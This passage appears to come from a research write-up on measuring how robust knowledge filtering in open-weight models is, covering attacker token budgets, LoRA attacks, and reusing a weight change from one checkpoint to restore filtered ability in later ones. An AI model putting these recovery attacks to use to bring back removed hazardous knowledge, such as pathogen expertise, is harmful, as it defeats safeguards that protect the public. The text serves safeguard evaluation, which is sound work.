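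A budget set in steps doesn't grow, but the amount of work it allows depends on the batch size. In the chess experiments, attacks of 25 steps or more took 4.3 to 6.6 times as many steps when the batch size was cut to a quarter, but only 1.1 to 1.65 times as many tokens. An attacker who trained only LoRA adapters of rank 4 or 16, or a single upper layer, needed 1.3 to 7.4 times as many tokens as one who trained all the weights.

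A developer also can't carry a test result over from one release to the next, because the models change. If a test allows the attacker 1% of the tokens needed to learn from scratch, a filtered model with a head start of 1 passes, because recovery takes 3.2% by the rough formula above. A successor filtered the same way but with a head start of 2 fails, because recovery takes only 0.34%. It is unclear how general this is. When Marosi and Antal filtered whole subjects out of models with 20 million to 300 million parameters, the share of subject tokens needed to close half the gap showed no trend with model size.

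If an attacker's token budget is a fixed share of pretraining, it grows with the pretraining run. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, 0.055% would be 11 billion tokens. The supply of papers about dangerous pathogens doesn't grow at that rate, so the attacker in such a test would mostly be training on the same papers repeatedly.

Attackers can also sometimes reuse the result of an earlier attack. Marosi and Antal took the change in weights that had taught one checkpoint of a chess model to respond to check and added it to later checkpoints from the same training run. In the smallest models, the probability assigned to legal moves rose from 33–37% to 61–62% without any further training. The change did not help models that had started from different random weights. If the same holds for language models, an attack on an open model might still work after the developer updates the model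 by training it further, and reusing the attack would take almost no compute.

The ratio to a reference model should stay accurate for longer than any of these. If a new optimizer cut the tokens needed for all training by a factor of ten, version B would need 3 million tokens and the reference model 4 million, and the ratio would still be 75%. The ratio would change only if somebody found a technique that was particularly good at bringing out hidden knowledge, as the long warm-up was against TAR. But the attack would take a tenth as many tokens as before, so a developer who quotes the ratio should also give the number of tokens and the date.
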